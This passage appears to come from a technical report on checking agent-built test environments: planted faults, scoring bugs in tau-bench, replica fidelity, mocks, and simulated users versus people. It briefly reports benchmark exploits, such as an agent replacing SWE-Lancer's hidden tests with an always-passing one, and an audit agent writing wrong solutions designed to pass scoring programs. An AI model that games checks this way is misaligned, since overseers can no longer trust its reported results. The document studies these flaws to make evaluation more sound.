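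Meta has since used planted faults to look for real ones in new code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model reads a proposed change and lists what could go wrong with it. The model plants those faults in the previous version, writes tests that detect them, and runs the tests on the new version. The method takes the previous version's behaviour as correct, so it doesn't depend on the new code being correct. But it can't find faults that existed before the change.

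A test may also fail because the programmer changed the behaviour intentionally. Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 generated tests and reported 41 suspicious failures to engineers, who confirmed eight as real bugs, including four that would have caused serious failures. The other 33 reports were false alarms, though engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each one.

### Testing the whole environment

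An agent-built check can also have faults in its replicas or scoring code, which ordinary mutation testing does not alter. A team can test these parts by changing one thing at a time and comparing the check's verdict with the known right answer. The table gives examples for software that closes a dismissed employee's account.

| What the team runs or changes | Example | Result if the check works |
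|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | It stops at once and the account stays open | Fail |
| An agent that only talks | It reports that it has closed the account but changes nothing | Fail |
| A known-correct solution | A script closes the right account | Pass |
| A fault in the output | The software closes a colleague's account | Fail |
| A fault in the replica | The twin confirms the closure but leaves the account open | The known-correct solution fails, which reveals the fault |
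| A fault in the scoring code | The oracle accepts every run | The agent that does nothing passes, which reveals the fault |

#### Running an agent that does nothing

The do-nothing run takes very little effort, and it has exposed a serious problem in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests by talking to a simulated customer and changing a database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35%.

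The tasks the agent passed ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The harness counts a run as successful if the database stays the same. That is the right outcome, but an agent that does nothing passes just as one that looks up the rule and refuses does. To distinguish them, the harness would need further evidence, such as a record that the agent checked the ticket.

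Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks. In seven, a positive result did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten had flaws in the tasks or their set-up, which can open shortcuts or make a task impossible. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could replace the hidden tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

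#### Running a known-correct solution

The checklist also recommends including an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. *Anchor* (2026) reports that on 300 tasks in Odoo, a program for managing a business, the reference solution always received full marks and doing nothing always received zero.

These results rule out some serious faults, but each reference solution is only one way to do the task, so the check could still reject a different correct solution. If the same agent wrote both the reference solution and the oracle, the two may agree because both contain the same misreading of the task.

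When the reference solution fails, other results are hard to interpret. In an audit described in *Veritas* (2026), an agent read benchmarks' scoring programs and wrote wrong solutions designed to pass. The researchers ran these solutions to test 70 suspected flaws and confirmed 36, including a scoring program that accepted random numbers in place of survival times. But 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks, so a low score for the wrong solution would have meant nothing.

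#### Planting faults in the scoring code

Scoring faults can be harder to see than these. To score an agent, τ-bench's code runs the reference solution on the agent's own database and compares the results. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) found that this code did not restore the database afterwards. The first score was unaffected because the code had already recorded the agent's result. But Chen's harness scored each run again after the session ended, when the database already contained the correct answer, so even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

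Chen replayed 4,320 earlier runs on clean databases, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Of the 1,491 runs that really failed, 1,244 had originally passed, so *m* was 0.83 and about 31% of the original passes were false. The fault also changed the ranking of the four agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third.

Chen then planted faults in the scoring code to see whether eight checks would detect them. The faulty code behaved measurably differently from the original in 57 cases, and the checks detected 54 of them. Basic checks, such as do-nothing runs, known-correct runs and comparing the database before and after scoring, found only 34. To detect the other 20, Chen had to make the scoring code crash partway through, score the runs in a different order or spell a correct answer differently.

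None of the checks detected a fault that was already in the scoring code, which accepts a required number even when it is part of a longer one, so a reply of 540 can satisfy a requirement for 54. Chen wrote both the planted faults and the checks, and warns that 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown faults.

#### Faults in the replica

A known-correct solution can reveal a fault in a replica only if it triggers the fault. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes a simulated phone company. According to its documentation, the tool that adds mobile data works only on an active line, but someone had disabled the check for this in the code. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) replayed ten reference solutions for tasks involving this tool and another faulty one, and none triggered either fault.

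The researchers then constructed 1,120 runs that suspend a line, add data to it and reactivate it. The benchmark's scoring code gave all of them full marks. After the researchers repaired the tool so that it blocked adding data to a suspended line, the scoring code failed all 1,120. The researchers built these runs to trigger the fault, so the result doesn't show how often real agents encounter it.

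A team that plants a fault in a replica therefore also needs runs that reach it. In the earlier example, where the replica wrongly leaves an account open, the fault will go unnoticed unless some run tries to close an account and then looks at its status.

### Estimating how many real faults remain

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults a check has missed. Suppose a team plants 50 faults in a program, and the check finds 40 of them along with 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the check found 80% of both. There were then 12 / 0.8 = 15 real faults, and three remain. In general,

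estimated real faults = real faults found × faults planted / planted faults found

Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. If the check finds 40 of 50 planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, which would mean between about 14 and 18 real faults. The small number of real faults adds uncertainty.

Choosing the wrong faults to plant can cause a much larger error. In every row of the table, the check finds 40 of 50 planted faults and 12 real ones, so the estimated total of real faults is always 15.

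| True detection rate for real faults | Real faults in the program | Real faults still there |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 13 | about 1 |
| 80% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 24 | 12 |
| 30% | 40 | 28 |

If planted faults are harder to find than real ones, the estimated number of real faults will be too high. Andrews (2005) found evidence that faults planted by hand are harder to find than real ones, while faults generated by mutation operators resemble real ones more closely. When an agent builds the environment, the estimate seems more likely to be too low, because the agent has usually repaired its easy faults already.

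#### Faults planted by a related model

The estimate can also be too low if the model that plants the faults belongs to the same family as the checker, because it will tend to plant faults that the checker already looks for. Suppose a program contains 14 slips, of which the checker finds 80%, and eight errors from a misconception it shares with the builder, of which it finds 10%. On average, it finds 11.2 slips and 0.8 of the shared errors, or 12 faults in all. A related model plants 50 slips, and the checker finds 40. The formula again gives 15 real faults, with three still to be found. The program actually has 22, so ten remain, about seven of them from the shared misconception.

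Meta's system used one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to plant the faults, judge whether they changed the program's behaviour and write the tests. This is less of a problem for Meta's purpose, since a new test can be useful even if it covers only some kinds of fault. But a team that used one model in this way to measure *m* could get a figure far too low.

Bellibatlu and colleagues' results suggest that a checker's detection rate can depend heavily on the choice of planted faults. Their checker compares what a benchmark's tools do with what the documentation promises. When they planted faults of the types it was designed to find, it detected 11 of the 44 it could grade. When a general mutation tool planted faults without regard to those types, the checker detected 4 of 229. The second test used a small practice environment instead of the real tools, so the types of fault may not explain the whole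 difference.

A team can reduce this bias by planting faults from past production incidents, or by generating faults with a general mutation tool and a model from another family. It should also plant faults based on known misconceptions, such as the circumcircle mistake that many coding agents made, and calculate a separate detection rate for each kind of fault.

Estimating the number of real faults separately for each kind is less reliable, because the formula gives zero whenever the check finds none of that kind. If there are eight real faults of one kind and the check has a 10% chance of finding each, it has a 43% chance of finding none of them. The team could still tell from the low detection rate for planted misconceptions that the check is likely to miss real ones.

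## Simulated services and digital twins

Even a check with good tests can give the wrong result if its replica of an outside service responds incorrectly. The agent that wrote the replica may have made a mistake or lacked information about the service. If a language model generates the responses instead, it can also fail to keep the data consistent between requests.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulated environments for agents. The survey found established ways to check that an environment works correctly, but much less research on how closely an environment matches the real system.

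### How an agent builds a replica

*A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for cloud services, where programs rent virtual machines, networks and internet addresses through an API. Programmers already test such programs against handwritten replicas of these services. One replica, Moto, covered 236 of the 731 operations (32%) in four Amazon services. It covered only 5 of the 45 operations for the network firewall, and a program could create a firewall but not delete it.

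Bhatnagar and colleagues propose that a language model write the replica from the documentation, in five steps:

1. A program splits the documentation by resource, such as an internet address or a network, so that the model receives only the pages it needs. Amazon's documentation for virtual machines alone has more than 4,000 pages.
2. For each resource, the model lists the values to store. For each operation, it writes down which conditions must hold and which values change.
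3. The model connects the resources, because creating a network may also create smaller networks inside it.
4. Fixed checks look for behaviour that makes no sense in any such service, for example an operation that should only read data but also changes it.
5. The team sends the same requests to the replica and to the live service. The model looks for the cause of each difference and corrects the replica.

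For example, the documentation may state that users cannot delete an internet address while a machine's network connection still uses it. The model turns this sentence into a condition on the delete operation. In the last step, the team tries to delete an address that is in use and one that is free, in both the simulated service and the real one, and compares the results.

Hand-written replicas can lack such conditions too. Bhatnagar and colleagues mention a known fault in an existing emulator, which lets a program delete a private network that still contains an internet gateway. Amazon's real service does not allow this, so a program that deletes the network before the gateway would pass its tests on the emulator but fail in use.

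### What documentation leaves out

The fifth step is necessary because documentation can contain errors, lag behind the service, or omit behaviour that matters. In the table, the payment limit comes from a study described below, and the other examples are invented.

| Missing information | What the real service does | Defect that the replica would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A refund also removes the loyalty points earned on the order | The software goes on showing the old number of points |
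| Limit | The payment service declines charges above $100 | The software ships an order although the payment failed |
| Timing | The balance changes only an hour after the refund | The software sees the old balance and sends a second refund |
| Undocumented error | Two refund requests at the same moment produce an error | The software treats the error as a success |

In *MIRAGE*, Zhang (2026) tested a language model that stands in for a service and answers each request as it arrives. The 110 test scenarios came from three microservice applications, and many involved errors, limits and changing data. When the model could read the service's source code, the values visible to the calling program were right in 93% of the scenarios. When it had only the calling program's code and records of past traffic, this fell to 18%.

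A stronger model helped only slightly. But when Zhang gave the model one example of a real reply, the share of scenarios in which the replies had the right structure rose from 33% to 77%. The model had lacked information more than ability, which suggests that a few recorded replies from the live service may improve a replica more than a better model would. The 18% isn't an estimate for replicas built from good documentation, since the model had none in the test that produced it.

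*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) also reports a significant gap between real API replies and those of models given only documentation. In the same paper, models trained on real requests and replies from more than 7,000 APIs imitated the services more closely. StrongDM similarly builds its twins from unusual cases observed in the real services as well as from API descriptions.

### When the reply is right and the stored data are wrong

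A replica can give the correct reply and still store the wrong data. Suppose a customer with $10 of store credit returns a $40 item, and the builder's software asks a replica of the shop's payment service to refund the price as store credit. The replica confirms the refund but never changes the balance. If the customer then tries to buy something for $30 with the credit, the replica would decline a purchase that the real service would allow.

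| Request | Real service | Faulty replica |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | "Refund of $40 completed"; the balance is $50 | "Refund of $40 completed"; the balance is $10 |
| Pay $30 from the credit | Payment accepted; the balance is $20 | Payment refused; the balance is $10 |

The software did everything right, but the check is likely to reject it because the customer didn't get the item. The false alarm is also hard to trace because the run fails at the purchase, while the fault is in the refund, which looked successful.

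The same fault can cause a false pass. If defective software sends the refund request twice, the real balance rises to $90, while the replica's balance stays at $10 and its replies to both requests look normal. Comparing the final data with those of a reference solution won't reveal the error if the harness runs the reference solution in the same replica, because that run will also end with a balance of $10. Even software that never requested the refund would pass this comparison.

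To find the fault, a team has to read the balance before and after the refund and check that it went up by $40, because the wording of the replies won't reveal the error.

### How well language models keep track of data

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models make this kind of error when they simulate a service. The benchmark has 400 tool calls from 167 small simulated systems, such as one for managing investment funds and one for checking login codes. For each call, a model received the data stored before the call, the request and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and list every change to the stored data. Liu and colleagues ran the actual code to get the correct answers, so no model took part in the scoring.

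The seven models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5. They predicted the stored data correctly in 97–100% of cases where a call should change nothing, but in only 10–23% of cases where it should change something. Across all 400 cases, the best model was right in 42%, while a program that always predicted "no change" would have been right in 25%.

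Liu and colleagues later made a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table shows the range across the seven models in both sets.

| Changes that the call should make | Stored data right, original set | Stored data right, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–50% | 6–24% |

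The difficulty of a call depends on the kind of changes it makes as well as their number. Some large updates repeat one simple change, such as blocking a holiday home for ten days in a row, and several models got these right. These cases account for the small rise at seven changes. Updates were harder when each value needed its own calculation or belonged to a different record.

#### Errors that the reply conceals

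For DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, 50–64% of the wrong predictions on updates with three or more changes came with a fully correct reply, so an agent talking to the simulator would get no sign of the error. A more detailed breakdown by Liu and colleagues gives mostly higher shares, so half is a conservative estimate.

One call checks a login code that a user has typed in. It should change five values in three places. Six of the seven models gave the correct reply, but none predicted all five values. Four of them mispredicted the value that records a successful verification. If a later step reads that value, software that works correctly may ask the user to log in again, and the check may count this as a fault in the software.

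The models often left out records that a call creates as a side effect, such as a log entry. In failed cases that involved three or more changes and required new items, the models omitted new items 68–79% of the time, even though the code they were given included the instruction to create them. A model that has only documentation may have no indication that the record should exist.

Some models also refused valid requests for made-up reasons. When a user submitted three wildlife sightings, Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. DeepSeek called them duplicates sent within a minute, although they were more than eleven days apart. In another case, DeepSeek replied that a task was already complete, while the data it had just received listed the task as in progress. Errors like these would make correct software look broken in a check.

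#### How far these figures apply

The main results come from models running without their reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Switching it on made little difference, with the models right in 19–25% of the cases that required a change.

The scoring is strict, because one wrong value makes the whole prediction wrong. Some values are impossible to predict, such as the exact time the code ran. On the login call, Qwen identified all five values that should change but failed because its time was 34 seconds off, a difference that would matter to few checks.

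Unpredictable values explain only part of the result. For the six models that Liu and colleagues analysed in this way, such values occurred in 23–28% of the failures on updates with three or more changes. Even if the failures involving such values were counted as correct, the models would be right on only 30–42% of these updates.

Half of the original cases require three to six changes, so the overall figures would be too pessimistic for a service where most requests only read data or change one value. Some groups of larger updates contain only four to six cases, so one case can move their result by 17–25 percentage points. Today's strongest models are newer than the seven tested and may do better.

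In other ways the test was easier than real use. The models had the tool's code, which a team imitating another company's service normally doesn't have. They also received the correct data before every call, so a mistake in one call could not affect the next.

The 93% that Zhang measured with source code may differ from these results partly because that study scored what the calling program could see, and a value could count as right without matching exactly. Liu and colleagues found that a model can do well on visible replies while the data behind them are wrong. The models and services also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

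### Faults in replicas written as code

A coded replica can contain the refund fault too, if the agent that wrote it left out the line that updates the balance.

Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time if they don't cause an error message. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, found four of them in a sandbox (a closed test environment) built for a study of legal compliance. The study simulated a Hong Kong investment firm with 415 contacts. It tested whether an agent assigned to e-mail clients would write to people it had no right to contact while a manager pressed it to reach more people. The table's last column gives each fault's probable effect on the verdict.

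| Fault in the sandbox | What happened to the agent | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| A search in an unfamiliar format returned no results instead of an error | It learned, wrongly, that no client matched | A sound agent seems to have missed its clients |
| The search ignored misspelled field names | It received the whole database and believed it had a filtered list | An honest slip looks like a decision to contact everyone |
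| Every portfolio returned the same believable figures | It had no way to notice that it had looked up the wrong client | The agent's mistakes stay hidden |
| The search always listed the most suitable contacts first | A wider search returned only fifty contacts, none of them off limits | The agent can't break the rule, so it seems to obey it |

The fourth fault would have spoiled the main result, because the sandbox kept the agent away from the people it was not supposed to contact. No test failed, and Voroshilov found the fault by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45.

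The scoring had faults as well. A summary table left out one of the rules, so a violation that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zero. The analysis also counted e-mails as sent when the sandbox had blocked them.

Voroshilov then wrote a script with fifteen checks to run before each experiment. A team can check a replica the same way, by sending it requests whose correct results the team knows. For example, it can misspell a field name and expect an error, look up two clients and expect different figures, or search for a record near the end of the database. One researcher's account of one sandbox doesn't show how common such faults are, but these checks take little time.

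#### Websites that no one could use

Faults are common when a model generates a whole environment at once. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model create 500 websites to train web agents. The sites, which included shops, banks and government offices, had an average of 12.4 defects each. Some defects were cosmetic, such as "TBD" in place of a price, but others made a task impossible, such as an "Add to cart" button that didn't work.

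Only 48.6% of the tasks on these sites were possible to complete. In a check, the rest would cause false alarms, because no software could pass them. Simple rules that looked for broken links and invalid data raised the share only to 53.2%. After a longer process, in which language models also looked for contradictions and traced each task from start to finish, 94.8% of the tasks were possible.

These sites were invented rather than copied from existing ones, so the figures measure only how often a generated environment has internal faults. A replica of a real service can be free of such faults and still behave differently from the original.

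### Letting a model propose changes and code check them

Zhang and colleagues also tried combining the two kinds of replica. Ordinary code handles steps such as opening a page or scrolling. When a step should change stored data, such as placing an order, a language model proposes the change. The code accepts it only if the operation is allowed at that point, the change affects only permitted fields, and the new data satisfy the site's general rules. Otherwise, the data stay unchanged and the simulator records a rejection.

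The researchers compared this design with three others on state fidelity, defined as how well the simulator's data agreed with data from a reference run.

| How the simulator changes stored data | State fidelity |
|---|---|
| A language model handles every step | 97.1% |
| A model proposes changes and code checks them | 96.3% |
| A model proposes changes and nothing checks them | 88.2% |
| The simulator never changes stored data | 71.5% |

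The simulator in the last row saves nothing but still scores 71.5%, because most steps on a website don't change any data. The other designs are therefore better compared by how much of the remaining 28.5 points they gain. A model that handles every step gains about 90% of them, and the design with checks gains 87%, but only 59% when the checks are removed.

The checked design also used fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), at 3,900 per run instead of 22,400, and it completed 1,820 runs an hour instead of 210. It is the better choice of the two for a team that wants to run thousands of scenarios.

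But this kind of checking can only reject changes that break a rule. A rule against negative balances would stop some wrong payments but not the faulty refund, because leaving the balance at $10 breaks no general rule. To catch it, the team would have to add a rule that a refund must raise the balance by the amount refunded. If the team can write that rule, it can usually write the refund operation as code, and then it no longer needs the model for that step.

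### How errors build up during a run

A small error rate per step can affect a large share of long runs. If each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then a run of *n* steps is free of error with probability

P(no error in *n* steps) = *p*ⁿ

At 97% accuracy per step, 0.97²⁰ is 0.54, so only 54% of 20-step runs are free of error.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
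|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

Errors are not usually independent, and this can raise or lower the result. If they are concentrated in difficult operations, more runs have no errors. Suppose half of the runs use simple operations with 99.5% accuracy and the other half use difficult ones with 94.5%. The average is still 97%, but 61% of 20-step runs now have no errors.

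Once a model makes a mistake, it works from false data and may make more. It can also lose earlier data. Zhang's system gives the model only the last 20 requests and replies, so if a customer put an item in the basket 21 requests ago and it hasn't appeared in a request or reply since, the model has no record of it.

In a coded replica, by contrast, the same scenarios fail every time until somebody repairs the faulty operations. Suppose a replica has 100 operations, three of them faulty, and each scenario uses 20 different operations chosen at random. About 51% of the scenarios avoid all three faults, which is close to the 54% above.

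StrongDM's rule is to compare a twin with the live service until it finds no more differences. If a team tries 300 randomly chosen requests and finds no differences, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of requests differ. At a rate of 1%, 18% of 20-step runs would still contain an error. The requests must also resemble those that the scenarios send, and the team must compare the stored data as well as the replies.

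An error in the data matters only if a later step uses the data or the oracle checks them. If 46% of runs contain an error, and a tenth of those errors would make correct software fail, the false-alarm rate *a* rises by at most 4.6 percentage points. An error near the start of a run is more dangerous than one near the end because more later steps can depend on it.

### Mocks in tests written by coding agents

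Many checks use mocks instead of a working replica, and coding agents often write them. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Agents wrote or helped write 48,563 of these commits.

Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other commits. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Mocks here include every kind of stand-in, even "fakes", which are simplified but working versions of a component. Agents relied mostly on plain mocks, while people used fakes and other kinds quite often.

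This doesn't prove that agents use too many mocks. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by searching the code for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", and they didn't test whether the mocks hid any bugs. Agents may also work on projects or tasks that need more mocks. If an agent's work left no trace in a commit, it would count as human work, so the true difference could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

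In one application that Zhang tested, the payment service declines charges above $100. A stand-in that replayed recorded traffic approved a charge of $100.01 because the recordings contained no declined payment. Tests that use this stand-in would therefore never run the code that should handle a declined payment, and would miss any errors in it.

Across all 110 scenarios, the replayed answers had the right values at most 1% of the time. The recordings didn't include the contents of the replies, which put this method at a disadvantage, but another method that had real contents from successful requests reached only 7%. Recordings of normal traffic are a poor guide to errors and limits, which are often what a team most needs to test.

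Mocks are also risky when the same agent writes both the code and the mock, because the test then checks the code only against the agent's own beliefs about the service. Suppose a payment service returns amounts in cents, but the agent believes it returns dollars. The agent writes code that expects dollars and a mock that returns dollars, so the test passes. In real use, the service returns 2,500 for a $25 charge, and the software records it as $2,500.

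Hora and Robbes recommend that teams put guidance on mocks in coding agents' instruction files. Such guidance could require a working replica for payments and permissions.

*MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates mocks from an API's specification and repeats each test with different mock replies, including failures and unusual cases. These tests would run the code for a declined payment if the specification includes payment failures, but they wouldn't correct a wrong unit in the specification.

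The team needs at least one reply from the real service to do that. Comparing a recorded $25 payment with the mock would reveal the confusion between dollars and cents. To learn about the $100 limit, the team would also need to record a payment that the service declined.

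## Simulated users and how they differ from people

When an agent-built check tests conversational software, a simulated user usually takes the customer's place. Its messages determine what the agent under test has to do, so a simulated user that behaves unlike a real customer can cause a wrong verdict even if the replica services and the oracle work correctly.

### How a simulated user works

Many studies of simulated users rely on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark in which an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of its retail tasks. The simulating model plays Yusuf Rossi, who has received an order and wants to exchange two of the items. The model gets the following instructions, which the agent never sees.

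| Part of the instructions | Content in this task |
|---|---|
| Goal | Exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home |
| Facts | Name, ZIP code and order number |
| Fallback | If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with an RGB backlight, exchange only the thermostat |
| Persona | Detail-oriented, and wants to settle everything in one go |

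On each turn, the simulating model reads its instructions and the conversation so far, then writes the customer's next message. The agent looks up the order, asks a question or changes the database, and replies. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026), the simulating model in τ-bench has instructions to reveal information gradually and not to invent any. The model ends the conversation with a stop marker once it has reached the goal.

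The harness scores the run without input from the simulated user. To pass, the agent must produce the same final database as the reference solution, and its replies must contain all the information the task requires. Other checks, such as StrongDM's, use a judging model, which can accept more than one good outcome but may be biased towards agents built on similar models.

Suppose the shop has no suitable keyboard. If the simulated customer forgets the fallback and accepts a keyboard without a backlight, an agent that does as he asks will be wrongly marked as failing. If he mentions the fallback in his first message, an agent that never asks about alternatives can pass. That agent could exchange the wrong items for a real customer who mentions the fallback only when asked.

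### Replacing the simulator with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks. The researchers then had 31 models play the same customers, with the same GPT-5.2-based agent and scoring rule.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient one. If the results with people are treated as the true ones, at least 14.2% of all runs passed with that simulator but would have failed with a person. The agent failed 36.4% of the time with people, so these runs are at least 39% of the failures, which gives a lower limit for *m*.

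The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite and 1.0% were shorter than three words, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. In a task about returning an air purifier, one participant identified himself with only a name and ZIP code and took eight turns. GPT-4o explained in full sentences what the customer knew and had forgotten, and finished in three turns.

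In another task, the agent found a reservation that didn't match the trip the customer had described. The participant kept writing that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o apologised, then told the agent to add three bags to the reservation.

However, the agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions. A simulator that lowers the success rate is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

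#### The User-Sim Index

To compare the simulators, the researchers combined six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of the scores concern behaviour. For each feature, such as the share of polite turns, the score compares the simulator's value *M* with the human value *H*:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

A feature scores 100 when the two values being compared are equal. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48, and its share of very short turns scores about 7. The score for each kind of behaviour is the average of its feature scores.

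The fifth score measures how well the simulator predicts the agent's success. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ *w*_b |*s*_b − *h*_b|

Here *w*_b is the share of tasks in group *b*, and *s*_b and *h*_b are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. The absolute values prevent errors in opposite directions from cancelling. For example, an agent might succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones with simulated users, but on 80% and 50% with people. If the two groups are the same size, both overall averages are 65%, but the ECE is 10 percentage points.

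The sixth score compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings. The index is the average of all six scores. In the table, the first column of scores compares the groups of human participants with each other. Among the simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index.

| Score | What it compares | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Politeness, length and variety of messages | 87.4 | 31.5 | 45.1 |
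| Information | How much users reveal, and how early | 97.9 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 72.4 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Answers to a survey after the conversation | 97.4 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 71.2 | 76.0 |

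Outcomes matter most for deciding whether a pass predicts success in real use, but they make up only a sixth of the index. GPT-4o predicted outcomes almost as well as one group of people predicted another's, even though its style was very different from theirs. DeepSeek had a higher index than GPT-4o and a slightly lower outcome score, although the difference in outcome scores is within the margin of error. A team that wants to estimate an agent's success rate should therefore look at the outcome score separately.

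The behaviour scores are also approximate. The researchers counted words and phrases across all of a user's turns, so the "reaction to errors" score includes frustration unrelated to the agent's errors.

#### Kinder ratings, except for task success

After each conversation, people and models answered the same survey about the agent. On a three-option scale for how human-like the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's, or 55% of the scale's range. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also higher, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the range.

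The paper's detailed results are more mixed than its abstract, which describes simulated feedback as uniformly more positive than people's. GPT-5.1 rated task success slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points. A team therefore can't correct the ratings by subtracting a fixed amount from all of them.

Participants also often disagreed with τ-bench's scoring. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that were scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those scored as passes. Some of the failed runs may have reached a good solution that didn't match the reference database. In others, the participant may not have noticed that the agent changed the wrong record. The 63.6% figure is therefore a good baseline for the effect of replacing people with models, but a less certain measure of how often the agent helped.

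### Participants in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, using participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first tested a GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks with different models simulating the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference this large could easily change which of two agents looks better if a team tests them with different simulators.

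To compare simulated users with people, the researchers sorted the tasks by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a customer simulated by GPT-4o. They chose three tasks at each of the six possible success counts, from zero to five. Each participant completed four of these 18 tasks.

American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50.0%. But the expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.1 points, because the simulated runs underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded.

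Some of the difference on hard tasks may come from how the researchers sorted them. Five failures can be bad luck, and another run with the same simulator might succeed. If every true success rate were equally likely beforehand, tasks that failed five times would succeed about 14% of the time on another run, which could explain almost half of the 30.8%. But tasks with three successes out of five would then succeed about 57% of the time, so sorting doesn't explain why people did so much worse on those tasks.

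#### Differences between groups of people

The simulated average also hid large differences between speakers of two American dialects.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

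The difference between the dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. All the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black and everyone in the other dialect group was White, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between these groups. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people.

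Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded on 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. These differences were not statistically significant, but the simulator's calibration errors were larger for all three groups than for young speakers of Standard American English. A single simulated customer can therefore forecast reasonably well for one group and much worse for another.

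Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures, but only 24.5% of those with people. Human participants misunderstood the task or completed only part of it more often than simulated users did. A team that studies only simulated failures may correct the agent's mistakes but overlook the agent's inability to help a confused customer.

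#### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that simulated users were more polite than people and usually raised the agent's average success rate. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users and people had similar average message lengths and numbers of turns, while Zhou's participants wrote many more very short messages than GPT-4o. Both results can be true, because a person who alternates between two-word answers and long explanations can have the same average as a model that always writes medium-length messages.

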